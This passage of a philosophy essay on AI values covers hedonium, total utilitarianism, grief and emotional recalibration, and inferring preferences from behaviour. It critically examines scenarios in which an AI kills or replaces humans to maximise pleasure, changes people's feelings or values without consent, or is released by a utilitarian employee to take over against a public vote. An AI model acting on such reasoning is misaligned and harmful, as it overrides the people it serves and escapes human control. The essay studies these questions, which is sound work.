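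A utilitarian might answer that such a moment is impossible, because perhaps nothing can feel pleasure unless it also remembers, expects and wants things. Hedonium would then have to consist of something like lives. That could be true, but the argument makes the value of lives depend on a fact about how minds work. Anyone who would be dismayed to learn that pleasure doesn't require a life must already care about lives for some other reason.

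The utilitarian could instead add the condition that pleasure counts only as part of a life. Mara's pleasure would still count, but the condition needs a justification. The obvious ones, that lives contain relationships or that things happen in them for a reason, suggest that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. The condition might also exclude the pleasures of simple animals, which most utilitarians want to count.

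Another answer is that pleasure matters because it is good for someone. On that view, an AI should start with the individuals and ask what would benefit them, and using Mara's atoms to please something else would not benefit her. Total utilitarians can agree that pleasure matters for this reason, but point out that the new minds would also be individuals, whose pleasures are good for them. They can't easily explain why Mara should have priority over a larger number of these minds, so they still have to answer whether it would be right to kill her.

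### Killing and replacing everyone

Critics often object that negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, must approve of painlessly killing everyone, since the dead don't suffer. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians, who also count pleasure, face a problem at least as serious. In a case called Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all sentient beings on the planet and replace them with others, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the people killed had no suffering in their lives. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases.

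The total can also rise while suffering gets worse. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of pleasure and 40 of suffering, and its replacements would have 500 and 300. The total rises from 60 to 200, so a traditional utilitarian should favour the replacement, even though suffering would increase more than sevenfold. Knutsson thinks this is harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. We tend to excuse a police officer who shoots someone to stop a murder, but creating extra pleasure doesn't seem nearly enough to justify a killing.

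Utilitarians have answers to smaller cases of this kind, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. One answer is that killing would rarely have the best results in real life, because surgeons make mistakes and people would stop going to hospital. Another is that agents do more good by keeping to a firm rule against killing than by judging each case separately. Both answers are convincing for surgeons but less so for an AI that could replace everyone at once. Nobody would be left to lose trust in it, and breaking the rule once might do more good than the rule had ever done.

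A utilitarian can also accept the conclusion and try to make it sound less terrible. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, thinks humans should step down if wiser and happier beings could take their place. He imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may have had a slow and peaceful succession in mind. Knutsson points out that a negative utilitarian could describe just as movingly all the torture that would never happen if everyone stepped down and nobody replaced them.

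In richard_ngo's discussion, Shulman instead gave far more weight to what people with different moral views could agree on than to the utilitarian case. Shulman argued that even utilitarians should commit to not harming the rest of society, because they will achieve more by trading with others than by fighting them. Knutsson asked about a dictator powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Shulman suggested that such a dictator might still worry about living in a simulation or about how similar rulers on other planets would act, but conceded that one could construct a case without these worries in which a utilitarian dictator would commit atrocities. Shulman thought this gave everyone else a reason to keep such people from gaining that much power.

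Wei Dai, another participant, proposed a version without the coercion. In it, nearly all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe, and somebody then invents beings capable of greater wellbeing. Utilitarianism seems to favour the humans voluntarily replacing themselves with these beings. One reader found this much less repugnant, because the humans would be acting on their own beliefs and harming nobody else.

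Dai's version helps separate two objections to hedonium. The first is that people who want to live would be killed, which accounts for much of the horror of Suboptimal Earth. That objection wouldn't apply if everyone consented. The second is that the universe would lose something valuable, and anyone who still objected would have to explain what. They might mention knowledge, love or the variety of human lives, and a hedonist would reply that these matter only for the pleasure they bring and that hedonium contains more pleasure than all of them.

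### Whether a copied moment would be happy

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, questions whether simple, endlessly copied hedonium would be happy at all. The argument starts from John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle concluded that a computer can't get meaning just from manipulating symbols. Armstrong agrees that symbols need something more, but thinks Searle was wrong about what that is.

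Armstrong compares four processes that go through the same steps of thought: Napoleon's mind at Waterloo, a process running in a robot on a real battlefield, a virtual Napoleon in a virtual battle, and a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance from randomly moving particles, and this one happens to think exactly what Napoleon thought. Searle would separate the living Napoleon from the other three. Armstrong instead separates the Boltzmann brain, because the others can predict what will happen around them and learn from the result, while nothing in the Boltzmann brain's surroundings corresponds to its thoughts about cavalry.

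The crudest hedonium would be a program that keeps a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it is ultimately happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe the worst agony possible. Armstrong thinks the program would have to do much of what people do for its symbols to refer to happiness. A program that recalls a happy memory has to store and use memories. One that expects things to get better must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, but identical copies running through identical moments would be right every time or wrong every time.

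Once the designers had supplied all this, they would have made something closer to a population of very happy agents than to pure hedonium. Armstrong says this would probably be acceptable.

Kaj Sotala argued in a comment on the essay that the Boltzmann brain processes the information it has correctly, much as a mathematician can reason soundly about perfect circles even though none exist. Sotala also doubted that what makes a thought meaningful is what makes an experience pleasant. Some theories of consciousness require that the whole system can use a piece of information and that the information appears to be about something happening now, within a world. An animal might meet those conditions and be as happy as any human. The complexity they require would then limit how densely one could pack pleasure into the universe, but it wouldn't prevent hedonium.

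Another commenter suggested filling the universe with "wireheaded" humans, whose brains receive constant electrical stimulation that produces pleasure. The commenter argued that they would surely feel real pleasure without having worthwhile lives. Armstrong replied by asking whether people who never used their memories or had new experiences were still human minds in the relevant sense. He suggested that if a surgeon could lobotomise them without making any difference, they might be as good as lobotomised already.

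Sotala's argument seems stronger. A baby with colic is in pain before it has any word or concept for pain, and renaming the pain would not relieve it. The point about swapped words works against a counter labelled "happiness" because nobody had reason to think the counter felt anything. By definition, a device that feels no pleasure isn't hedonium, so Armstrong's argument bears on how complex hedonium would have to be but doesn't settle whether a universe full of it would be good. The argument does raise a practical concern, since an AI could fill the universe with something that passed its designers' test for pleasure but felt nothing, and there might be no one left to discover the mistake.

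### Other things one could maximise

The problem may lie in maximising rather than in hedonism. Carlsmith observes that utilitarianism is "omnicidal, too", like the AI that turns everyone into paperclips, because human bodies are made of atoms that could be turned into hedonium. Maximising something other than pleasure would make little difference. A maximiser of beauty or fun would also find some arrangement of matter that produced more of it than people do.

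The earlier example of happiness and knowledge confirms this. Even an AI that maximised √(*H* × *K*) would replace Mara with a happier, better-informed mind that needed fewer resources to run. If the formula also included friendship, the AI would replace her with a mind that had better friends too. Adding more values to the formula would make the future contain more of what people value, but it wouldn't protect people alive now from being replaced.

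Carlsmith proposes caring directly about what other people want, as well as about what the universe contains. If Mara doesn't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill her. Carlsmith gives the example of an imaginary sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money making paperclips and keep them in neat boxes in the yard. A liberal society would allow this, as it allows stamp collecting, even though almost any other use of the money would produce more of what the neighbours value. Carlsmith thinks that even a peaceful alien civilisation that spent everything on paperclips should mostly be left alone, provided that nobody in it was suffering.

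Carlsmith doesn't want to extend this to satisfying every preference, since some people are sadists. The boundaries can also be hard to draw, because it isn't obvious what makes a resource someone's own, or when a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help the poor.

Carlsmith distinguishes the worry that an AI will kill people and take their property from the worry that its values will shape the rest of the future. Bostrom's one-galaxy preserve would answer the first worry if its borders were secure. Some people would consider the second answered too, on the grounds that nobody owns the other hundred billion galaxies. Others would think it a tragedy to leave nearly everything to a substance that never learned or loved anything. Respect for boundaries doesn't support their objection, because filling those galaxies with hedonium crosses no one's boundary.

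### How hedonium would seem from the inside

Hedonium sounds unappealing partly because people picture it from outside, as something like grey sludge or a rack of identical chips. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, objects to this picture in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. Anyone who could experience hedonium, Carlsmith writes, would find "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and something far beyond even that. A brain also looks unpromising from outside, but its appearance doesn't show what being in love feels like.

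The defence removes one bad reason for disliking hedonium, but it also relies on things hedonium would lack. Feelings of victory and love may be magnificent even with nobody to defeat or love, but people who refuse the experience machine already know that the experiences would feel real, and they refuse anyway. The imagined visitor who tries hedonium and finds it sublime also has a memory and a life to compare it with, while hedonium itself may have neither. If hedonium did approve of its own existence, that approval would be part of what its designers had built, so it would be as weak as evidence of value as Mara's contentment after the AI had changed her mind.

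In an example of Carlsmith's, a physicist named Phoebe has signed and notarised a statement that nobody is to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, who has been reading philosophy, kidnaps her in her sleep and puts her in one, where she feels more pleasure than before and understands less physics. This seems wrong, at least to Carlsmith, because Allan overrode her refusal. More intense pleasure wouldn't change that, since Phoebe never denied that the machine would be pleasant.

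A hedonist could cite Rawlette's claim that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly, by feeling it. Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that we have some special, direct access to our experiences. Through it, we might learn exactly what pleasure is like, but we would still have to ask whether pleasure is good and whether anything else is. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, feeling pleasure acquaints us only with part of the natural world. If goodness is identical with some natural property, we still have to work out which one, and experiencing one candidate vividly doesn't show that it is the right one.

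### What uncertain utilitarians would do

Many people who sympathise with utilitarianism say that the real utilitarians they know wouldn't build hedonium. They say those utilitarians are unsure whether hedonism or utilitarianism is true, and wouldn't stake the universe on a theory that might be wrong. This claim about people doesn't change what the theory implies, but it would be reassuring if true.

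How much protection uncertainty gives depends on how a person handles it. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in hedonism and 40 per cent confident in a theory that values flourishing civilisations, and scores the best possible future as 1 on each theory. If value rises in proportion to resources on both theories, each unit of resources has a higher expected value as hedonium. Someone who maximises expected value would then turn everything into hedonium, so uncertainty alone would protect nobody.

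The result changes if a civilisation gets most of its value from a modest share of resources. If its value is the square root of its share, for example, someone 50 per cent confident in hedonism would maximise expected value by reserving a quarter of the universe for civilisation. At 90 per cent confidence, they would still reserve about 0.3 per cent, or 300 million galaxies out of a hundred billion. These figures assume that value can be compared across the two theories, which philosophers dispute. But they suggest why Shulman thinks it overconfident to deny civilisation even one galaxy, since that would require nearly complete certainty in hedonism.

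If designers made total pleasure an AI's fixed objective, the AI would act as if hedonism were certainly true, however much they doubted it themselves.

### Hendrycks's charge against the AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the danger is already practical. He claims that people with utilitarian views hold influential positions at leading AI companies, above all at Anthropic, and that some of them might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. He allows that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, and that their ideal may be closer to Bostrom's compromise. He also cites a division by Shulman and Bostrom of 99.99 per cent to 0.01 per cent, with humans getting the 0.01 per cent. If there were a hundred billion galaxies to divide, humans would get ten million.

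Hendrycks objects that nobody can control the outcome that precisely. Suppose the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian employee might see this as the loss of an enormous amount of future wellbeing and be tempted to release an AI that could take over, accepting some risk that humans would eventually die out. This reasoning is consistent with total hedonistic utilitarianism, which implies that people should accept a substantial risk to one planet for better odds of filling a hundred billion galaxies with bliss.

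Hendrycks's evidence that real people would reason this way is weaker. Much of it concerns personal connections. For example, Anthropic's chief executive once shared a house with a founder of two central organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. That founder now works at Anthropic. Such ties make it likely that these people know utilitarian arguments well, but they don't show that any of them thinks only pleasure matters or would defy a public vote.

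The essay's numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks treats the larger group as utilitarians and describes no survey behind either figure. But someone could believe that AIs will be morally superior because they will be more honest or more just, without holding any view about total pleasure. The 10 per cent figure is alarming if it is even roughly right, but it doesn't measure how many people want hedonium.

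Hendrycks also quotes two writers connected with Forethought, the group behind *No Easy Eutopia*. Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson has suggested that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AIs with a single human ruler, not a democracy. Adelstein's proposal does show the willingness to hand over power that worries Hendrycks, but Forethought is a think tank and doesn't build AI systems.

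Some people in the movement took the charge seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the essay excellent and well informed, and urged the movement's members to have an answer ready. Commenters offered several, though they couldn't speak for the executives whom Hendrycks names. One thought the essay misrepresented a movement that is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. Another pointed out that an AI that escaped human control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal and produce no bliss, so even someone who wanted a universe of happy machines should want developers to solve alignment first.

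That second answer covers an AI with an arbitrary goal, but not one that developers have successfully built to maximise pleasure, which is the case Hendrycks's argument depends on. Even then, utilitarians could have reasons to keep humans in control, for example if they doubted that machines can feel anything or feared that machines would mostly suffer. Those reasons would weaken as evidence grew that machines can feel and wouldn't mostly suffer.

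Hendrycks proposes an alternative called Eigenism, which holds that how much individuals care about each other's wellbeing should depend on how closely they are connected. A parent may care more for her child than for a stranger, and humans needn't give way to happier machines. Commenters objected that people often feel most connected to others of their own sex or race, and that impartial concern for strangers has helped correct some of the worst moral errors in history, including slavery. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. Eigenism would protect Mara from replacement as long as those with power felt connected to her, but it is unclear how well it would protect her if an AI held that power, since an AI has no family or hometown.

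## Arguments that pain and unwanted emotions are part of valuing

An AI could leave everyone alive and remove only the feelings they dislike, a more modest aim than filling the universe with hedonium. Mara's AI offers to remove her grief. Louis Menand, writing in *The New Yorker*, imagined a pill with much the same effect. According to a question sent to the website AskPhilosophers, the pill relieves the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite that follow a death without weakening the mourner's love or memories. If those symptoms fade after six months anyway, a mourner who takes the pill today will feel as she would have felt then. One philosopher replied by comparing the pain of grief with a headache. Headaches are natural too, but people take aspirin for them, so anyone who refuses the pill should be able to explain the difference.

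Unpleasant feelings may contribute to valuing in at least three ways. They may be useful signals. They may be fitting, meaning their objects merit them, as a death merits grief. Or being disposed to feel them may be part of caring about someone. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for an AI. An AI could replace a signal with a better one, but removing Mara's grief would not make it unfitting, because her sister would still be dead. And if caring includes a disposition to grieve, an AI that removed the disposition would remove some of the caring.

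### Feelings as signals

Someone who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away because it hurts. Power (2006), in *The End of Suffering*, quotes Nick Bostrom, who thinks all suffering is bad in some way but much of it currently serves a necessary function. Without the pain of burns, people would need another system that moved the hand just as fast. Bostrom considers psychological pain a much more complex case, since it also drives people to improve themselves and their circumstances.

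Emotions can also be informative, and the psychologists Cameron and Spring defend outrage partly for this reason. Much of the information in grief is about the mourner. Cholbi (2017), in *Finding the Good in Grief*, points out that grief usually includes anger, fear and even joy as well as sadness, and that each gives the mourner evidence of what she cares about. Mara might find that she misses her sister most when she is stocktaking. She could then learn that she keeps the shop more because she and her sister grew up in it than for their grandfather's sake. If the AI ended her grief before asking her about selling, she would have to decide without that evidence.

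Still, this gives grief only instrumental value. After eleven years, Mara learns nothing new from her back pain, and her grief can't prevent a death that has already happened. An AI that understood her well could tell her why the shop matters to her. If feelings were only signals, Mara would have little reason to keep them once she had learned what she could from them.

### Fitting emotions

A feeling can be fitting even if it does no good. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, discusses a 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley did not deny that white Americans had treated black Americans terribly, but warned that angry politics would end badly for black Americans. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse, but argues that this doesn't make it inappropriate. If an unfaithful lover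 tells his partner, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more", he Gives her a reason to hide her anger or get rid of it, but doesn't show that she is wrong to be angry.

Srinivasan holds that anger is apt only if it responds to a real moral violation, the angry person knows about the violation and is angry because of it, and the anger is in proportion to it. If we replace "moral violation" with "loss", Mara's grief meets most of these conditions. Her sister did die, Mara knows it, and that is why she grieves. Proportion is harder to judge, because nobody can say how much grief is fitting two winters after a sister's death.

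The test also explains how grief differs from a headache, which isn't about anything and so can't be fitting or unfitting. A phobia is about something, but Cholbi (2018) observes in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* that phobias make people fear things that don't merit fear. An AI that cured Mara of a fear of spiders would therefore be correcting a mistake, while one that ended her grief would not.

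Srinivasan argues that fitting feelings are worth having even when they don't change how a person acts. She imagines someone who holds all the right moral beliefs and always acts on them, but feels nothing about injustice. This person has done nothing wrong, yet something seems to be missing in her. Srinivasan compares feeling anger at injustice with appreciating beauty, which has a value beyond that of knowing that a thing is beautiful. A sceptic could object that only the person's actions matter, but Srinivasan replies that the same scepticism would also rule out the value of truth and knowledge. This reply should trouble anyone who would refuse the experience machine, but not a hedonist, who already denies that truth and knowledge are valuable in themselves.

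Dan Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) makes a similar argument about grief, starting from evidence that people grieve less than they expect. In one study it cites, nearly half of the people who had lost a spouse never showed even mild depression. In another, bereavement had a significant effect on depression and other symptoms only at two months. About a tenth of bereaved spouses even become dramatically happier. Moller suggests that we perceive value partly through our emotions, so quick recovery is a kind of blindness. After a few months, a widow still knows that her husband is dead, but she can no longer take in how much she has lost. If she wants to understand her own situation, she has a reason to regret this, even if she is better off.

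Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should grieve forever. Moller imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after half a century as after half an hour. They understand their losses perfectly and are miserable. Moller doesn't recommend their way of life and allows that our own may be close to the best overall. So Mara has a reason to keep her grief, since it is fitting, but other reasons can outweigh that one. Srinivasan likewise thinks giving up apt anger is a real sacrifice but may sometimes be worth it. Paytas (2022) goes further in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, granting that accurate appraisals of wrongdoing are rational but arguing that we should still abandon anger.

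On this view, Menand's pill does little harm, since the mourner loses six months of insight that she would soon have lost anyway. Mara would give up more, because her grief has already lasted two years and might last many more.

### Caring and the disposition to grieve

Harry Frankfurt, whom Moller quotes, wrote that a person who cares about something "makes himself vulnerable to losses". But Moller argues that caring doesn't require lasting distress. A widower who adapts to his wife's death within three months may still have loved her very much, since spouses make sacrifices for each other and suffer over each other's smallest misfortunes. Academics who fail to get tenure also recover much sooner than they expect, and nobody infers that they never wanted it.

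Moller imagines people he calls the Super-resilient, who adapt to loss at once. They would risk their lives for their spouses, but if a spouse drops dead in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. They seem to show that someone can be devoted to a person without being disposed to grieve for her. Most people still find them disturbing. Moller explains this partly by arguing that how much we matter to others depends on what would happen without us, just as a baseball player isn't important to a team that does equally well after he leaves.

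In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Aaron Smuts argues that we should be dismayed by the prospect of no longer caring about the people we loved. He doubts that the main problem with resilience is blindness to how much they mattered, since a mourner could remember exactly how much someone had meant to her and still have stopped caring.

If the AI removed only Mara's present distress, her feelings for the living would stay the same, and the question would be whether she still cared about her sister. If it removed her capacity to grieve, she would become one of the Super-resilient. She might still drive her best friend to hospital at three in the morning, but the friend would know that Mara would be fine the next day whatever happened. The friend might reasonably feel that she had lost something too. The Super-resilient make it doubtful that love requires a disposition to grieve,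 but most of us seem to want the people who love us to have that disposition.

Cholbi's later paper suggests how an AI might relieve Mara without making her indifferent. Cholbi thinks grief is an activity in which the mourner works out how to continue a relationship that can't go on as before, and that suffering is only one part of it. In Cholbi's view, grief is good for a person because it can bring self-knowledge, and there is no regular connection between how much people suffer and how much they learn. Someone who had an open and mature relationship with the dead person may do little more than miss them. If Cholbi is right, an AI could spare Mara much of the distress, provided she kept thinking about her sister and finding out what the loss had changed.

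### Unpleasant and unwanted feelings

Some people want feelings that hurt. After a close friend died, Augustine kept returning to whatever reminded him of the friend, and found that he "had no delight but in tears". In his earlier paper, Cholbi describes this as a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires and feelings. Augustine wanted to feel something he would ordinarily have wanted to avoid.

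Cholbi sees the pain of grief as part of a worthwhile activity, rather than something mourners endure only for a later benefit. If that were its only point, less pain would always be better. But if two siblings had similar relationships with their father and one suffers less after he dies, it isn't obvious that she is the luckier one. Cholbi used to run thirty miles a week and came to welcome the pain of running as part of an activity worth doing, though it still hurt. Similarly, *Romeo and Juliet* would not be better without Juliet's suicide.

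This is persuasive as a description of Augustine, but it is hard to reconcile with Cholbi's claim that grief is good because it leads to self-knowledge. If self-knowledge is the benefit, and more suffering doesn't reliably bring more of it, then the pain seems to be something bad that we accept for the sake of the benefit after all. *Grief's Badness and the Paradox of Grief*, a paper otherwise sympathetic to Cholbi, raises this possibility again. Cholbi could reply that someone who felt no pain at all would not be grieving.

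Whichever view is right, an AI that tried to remove "negative" emotions would be using the wrong category. Suppose Mara learned by phone that her sister had died, and her heart now pounds whenever the phone rings late at night. She regards her sadness about the death as her own and would not give it up, but she thinks of the panic as something that happens to her. Both feel terrible, but only the panic is unwanted. It is also unfitting, since late calls are usually wrong numbers.

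Diagnosis won't always separate disordered feelings from fitting ones. Kahane (2011) notes in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* that many people already take antidepressants when it is doubtful that they have a disorder. An AI could ask people which feelings they disown, but some would disown feelings that are fitting. A man who has cheated his business partner would probably want to be rid of his guilt. If the AI removed it, he would be happier but less likely to pay the money back.

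Victims can have reason to give up fitting emotions too. Srinivasan calls it "affective injustice" when people must choose between anger that fits their treatment and their own interests. A woman whose colleagues call her hysterical whenever she objects to unfair pay might sincerely ask the AI to take her anger away. She would then feel better and get on better at work, but she would still be underpaid. In an interview about the paper (Srinivasan and Law 2026), Srinivasan now stresses that such anger most often harms the person who feels it where no organised movement can put it to use. The AI could therefore help the woman by changing her circumstances, but changing her mood might be easier. Srinivasan adds that plenty of anger is misdirected or has no real wrong behind it, so an AI that protected all anger would also be making a mistake.

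### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce agrees that minds need signals but denies that the signals have to hurt. He wants to replace pain and misery with what Power describes as a system of carrots of different sizes. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce argues that uniform pleasure is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent creature has to respond differently to good and bad news. It could do that if good news felt wonderful and bad news felt merely pleasant. Changing people in this way, which is called hedonic recalibration, would raise the whole range of their feelings while keeping the differences between them.

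Pearce expects the defence of emotional pain to sound quaint one day. Power reports that Zurich outlawed anaesthetics when they arrived in the nineteenth century, and that its city fathers justified the ban by calling pain a punishment for original sin. Pearce also rejects the idea that people need sorrow to appreciate joy. He argues that some people are depressed all their lives without needing any happiness to compare it with, so lifelong happiness should be possible too.

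Suppose a person's feelings run from −10 to +10. A death in the family feels like −10, a missed train like −1, and finishing a piece of work like +5. An AI could recalibrate her by changing each feeling *x* to 0.2*x* + 8, or it could set every feeling below zero to zero. The last row of the table gives the average feeling from a coin toss between the death and the finished work.

| | Now | 0.2*x* + 8 | Nothing below zero |
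|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| Missed train | −1 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Finished work | +5 | 9 | 5 |
| Coin toss between death and finished work | −2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Recalibration keeps the experiences in the same order and shrinks every gap between them to a fifth of its size, so the gap between the death and the missed train is still much larger than the gap between the missed train and the finished work. The cut-off makes the death and the missed train feel the same.

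The cut-off would also make her dangerous. Suppose she always chooses the option with the best average feeling, and she can either miss her train or toss the coin. At present she misses the train, because −1 is better than −2.5. After recalibration she still does, since 7.8 is better than 7.5. After the cut-off she tosses the coin and accepts an even chance of a death in the family. Yudkowsky gives the general reason in *Serious Stories*, an essay on whether a world without pain would be worth living in. Adding a trillion to the value of every outcome doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter.

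Real feelings are less exact than these numbers. If her mood drifts by up to a point in either direction for no reason, a missed train could now feel better than finished work, which could not have happened on the old scale. An AI could avoid this by raising every feeling by the same amount. Adding 21 would give 11, 20 and 26, which keeps the original gaps, but a death would then feel better than anything she can feel today. Pearce similarly suggests that even the low points of future minds could be higher than the best feelings humans can have now.

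A drop from 9 to 6 would also have to be urgent enough to make her pull her hand off the stove. If she became desperate to end the drop, she might be suffering again, now at 6. Yudkowsky asks whether mild pleasure would become the new agony and guesses that it wouldn't have to. His reasons are that the brain has separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, and that people born without pain don't seem to find ordinary pleasures unbearable.

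The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton, whom Power interviewed, thinks that a perfectly happy society would fall to one whose citizens were less happy and more driven. Pearce answers that very happy people are hard to dominate, and cites rats that stopped submitting to others when they were given Prozac. Rats are weak evidence about societies, and Pearce seems less sure in his replies to questions on The Philosophy Forum. There he says that the biggest risk of raising pain thresholds may be its unknown effect on society as a whole, and calls for research into how sensitivity to pain is related to empathy.

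### Feeling good about a death

If the AI had recalibrated Mara before her sister died, the news would have felt like a 6. That day would still have been the worst of her life, but she would have felt better than she does now when she finishes a piece of work.

Pearce says in the same replies that recalibration need not change anyone's core values, any more than it would change which football team they support. He is right in one sense, because recalibrated Mara would have given up almost anything to keep her sister alive, and the death would have left her worse off. She would still be vulnerable to loss in Frankfurt's sense, and her sister would still have mattered to her in Moller's sense.

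But grief seems to fit a death both because it is painful and because it is worse than other feelings. Cholbi quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that when someone we love dies, it seems better to be pained by the loss than to be indifferent. Being slightly less pleased than usual seems no better than indifference. A friend who told Mara about a terrible injustice would not want her to look only a little less happy. Srinivasan regards anger partly as a way of calling on others to share one's sense that something is bad, and a listener who felt only a milder pleasure would not be sharing it.

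Pearce's project depends on zero meaning something, because he wants to abolish exactly the experiences that fall below it, so he can't reply that zero is an arbitrary point like 0° Fahrenheit. He could better reply that zero marks the point at which an experience becomes bad for the person who has it, while her sense of what has happened depends on the drop in how she feels. People do sometimes feel sad while their overall mood is good, as when mourners laugh together at a funeral. If recalibration raised Mara's general mood but left her sadness in place, her grief could remain fitting, though some of its unpleasantness would remain too. If it made the sadness itself pleasant, it is hard to see why anyone would still call it sadness.

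Pearce concedes that such a change in human biology would, in practice, transform many human values, so Mara could not count on keeping hers.

### Which suffering to abolish

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), an alien species wants to remove pain from human life. A human starship first meets the Babyeaters, who eat most of their own conscious children and see this as central to morality. The humans are appalled and consider stopping them by force. Then the Super Happy People arrive, who feel no pain and are just as appalled that humans let their children suffer. They are kind and much more powerful than the humans, and they propose that all three species change. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, and the Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. The other two species would also adopt this custom, as a concession to the Babyeaters.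 In one ending, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blow up a star, killing 15 billion people, to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity.

Some readers sided with the aliens. They didn't think a life without suffering, with an unpleasant but harmless dietary custom, was nearly bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people. One can agree and still think humanity would lose something by changing, because being killed is a far greater loss. It is also awkward to object that nobody should force a species to change for its children's sake, since the humans in the story were ready to do that to the Babyeaters. The humans could reply that being eaten is far worse than being embarrassed, but the Super Happy People don't see a difference in kind.

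Other readers doubted that the aliens could do what they promised. Nobody has seen a sane human mind that can't suffer, so the aliens would have no model to aim at. If they removed shame and guilt along with the other painful feelings, people might behave worse. The aliens would then have to reduce aggression as well, which could upset something else. At each step they would probably fall back on their own psychology, and the result might be more alien than human. This is speculation about brains, and a sufficiently advanced species might know how to avoid these problems. But the table above does depend on the assumption that someone could adjust a person's feelings without changing anything else. The same readers thought humans would stay more recognisable if they controlled the changes themselves.

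In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers a smaller change. He observes that nobody would want to read about a world where nothing goes wrong, and wonders whether anyone should want to live there. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because people who love tragedies don't want to be in one. He thinks Pearce's plan is very probably feasible but is drawn to what he calls the path of courage. It would remove the pain that wears people down or destroys their minds, and make them strong enough to bear the rest. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, "but no broken people". For Mara, this might mean that her panic and sleeplessness ended but her sister's birthday was still a sad day.

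The path of courage keeps bad things feeling bad, but it has a drawback that recalibration avoids. If the AI halves every feeling below zero, the death feels like −5 and the missed train like −0.5, while the finished work still feels like +5. The coin toss between the death and the finished work then averages 0, which is better than −0.5, so someone who chose by her feelings would risk the death rather than miss the train. To prevent this without moving zero, the AI would have to halve her pleasures too. Otherwise she would have to remember that some things are worse than they feel and choose accordingly, as people already do when they put on a seat belt without feeling afraid.

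One commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky hadn't defined "intolerable", and saw no reason to keep the pain of a burnt finger if doctors could regrow the finger. Yudkowsky is wary of deleting large parts of human nature, but he has never lived without them and suspects he may only be afraid of a very different world. He also doubts that the path of courage would be a stable place to stop. Children who grew up without cancer or starvation would not think their world had already changed enough, and they might see heartbreak as the next disease to cure.

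## Whether irrationality can be told apart from values

Hardly anyone wants to be wrong, but to correct someone's reasoning without changing what she cares about, an AI needs a way to tell which part of her behaviour is error. Mara's AI attributes her attachment to the bookshop to the sunk-cost error. If she mainly wants financial security and can't bear to write off what she has already spent, the correction would help her get what she wants. If she wants to keep her grandfather's shop and knows what it costs her, the same correction would remove one of her values. In both cases she keeps opening the shop and losing money, so the AI can't tell them apart from that behaviour alone.

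### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could work this out from behaviour. They describe a person as a pair. Her reward, *R*, gives the value of each action in each situation. Her planner, *p*, turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning and all her biases. Together they produce her policy, *π*, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

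*p*(*R*) = *π*

The paper assumes the best case for the AI, in which it already knows *π* and so can predict everything Mara will ever do. The AI must then infer the planner *p* and the reward *R* from *π*, but far too many pairs fit. For any reward, some planner turns that reward into her actual behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output *π*.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every number in *R*, for example, wouldn't change which option is best for Mara. Other ambiguities disappear once the AI has watched a rational person in enough different situations. But more watching can't help here, because the AI already knows what Mara would do in every situation.

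### Five ways to refuse the tank

Suppose someone offers Mara a place in Nozick's experience machine and she refuses. The table gives five pairs that would each produce her refusal, with invented scores for each option.

| How she decides | What she values | Tank | Staying out | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher score | Pleasure and contact with reality | 4 | 7 | Staying out |
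| Adds 5 to whatever she has now, then picks the higher | Pleasure alone | 10 | 6 | The tank |
| Picks the higher score | Doing whatever she in fact does | 0 | 1 | Whatever she does |
| Picks the lower score | Avoiding whatever she in fact does | 0 | −1 | The opposite of whatever she does |
| Refuses regardless | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |

The top row describes a rational person with values besides pleasure, and the second describes a hedonist biased towards the status quo. An AI that believed the second row would cure her bias and help her into the tank. The other three rows fit her behaviour just as well, though they look silly.

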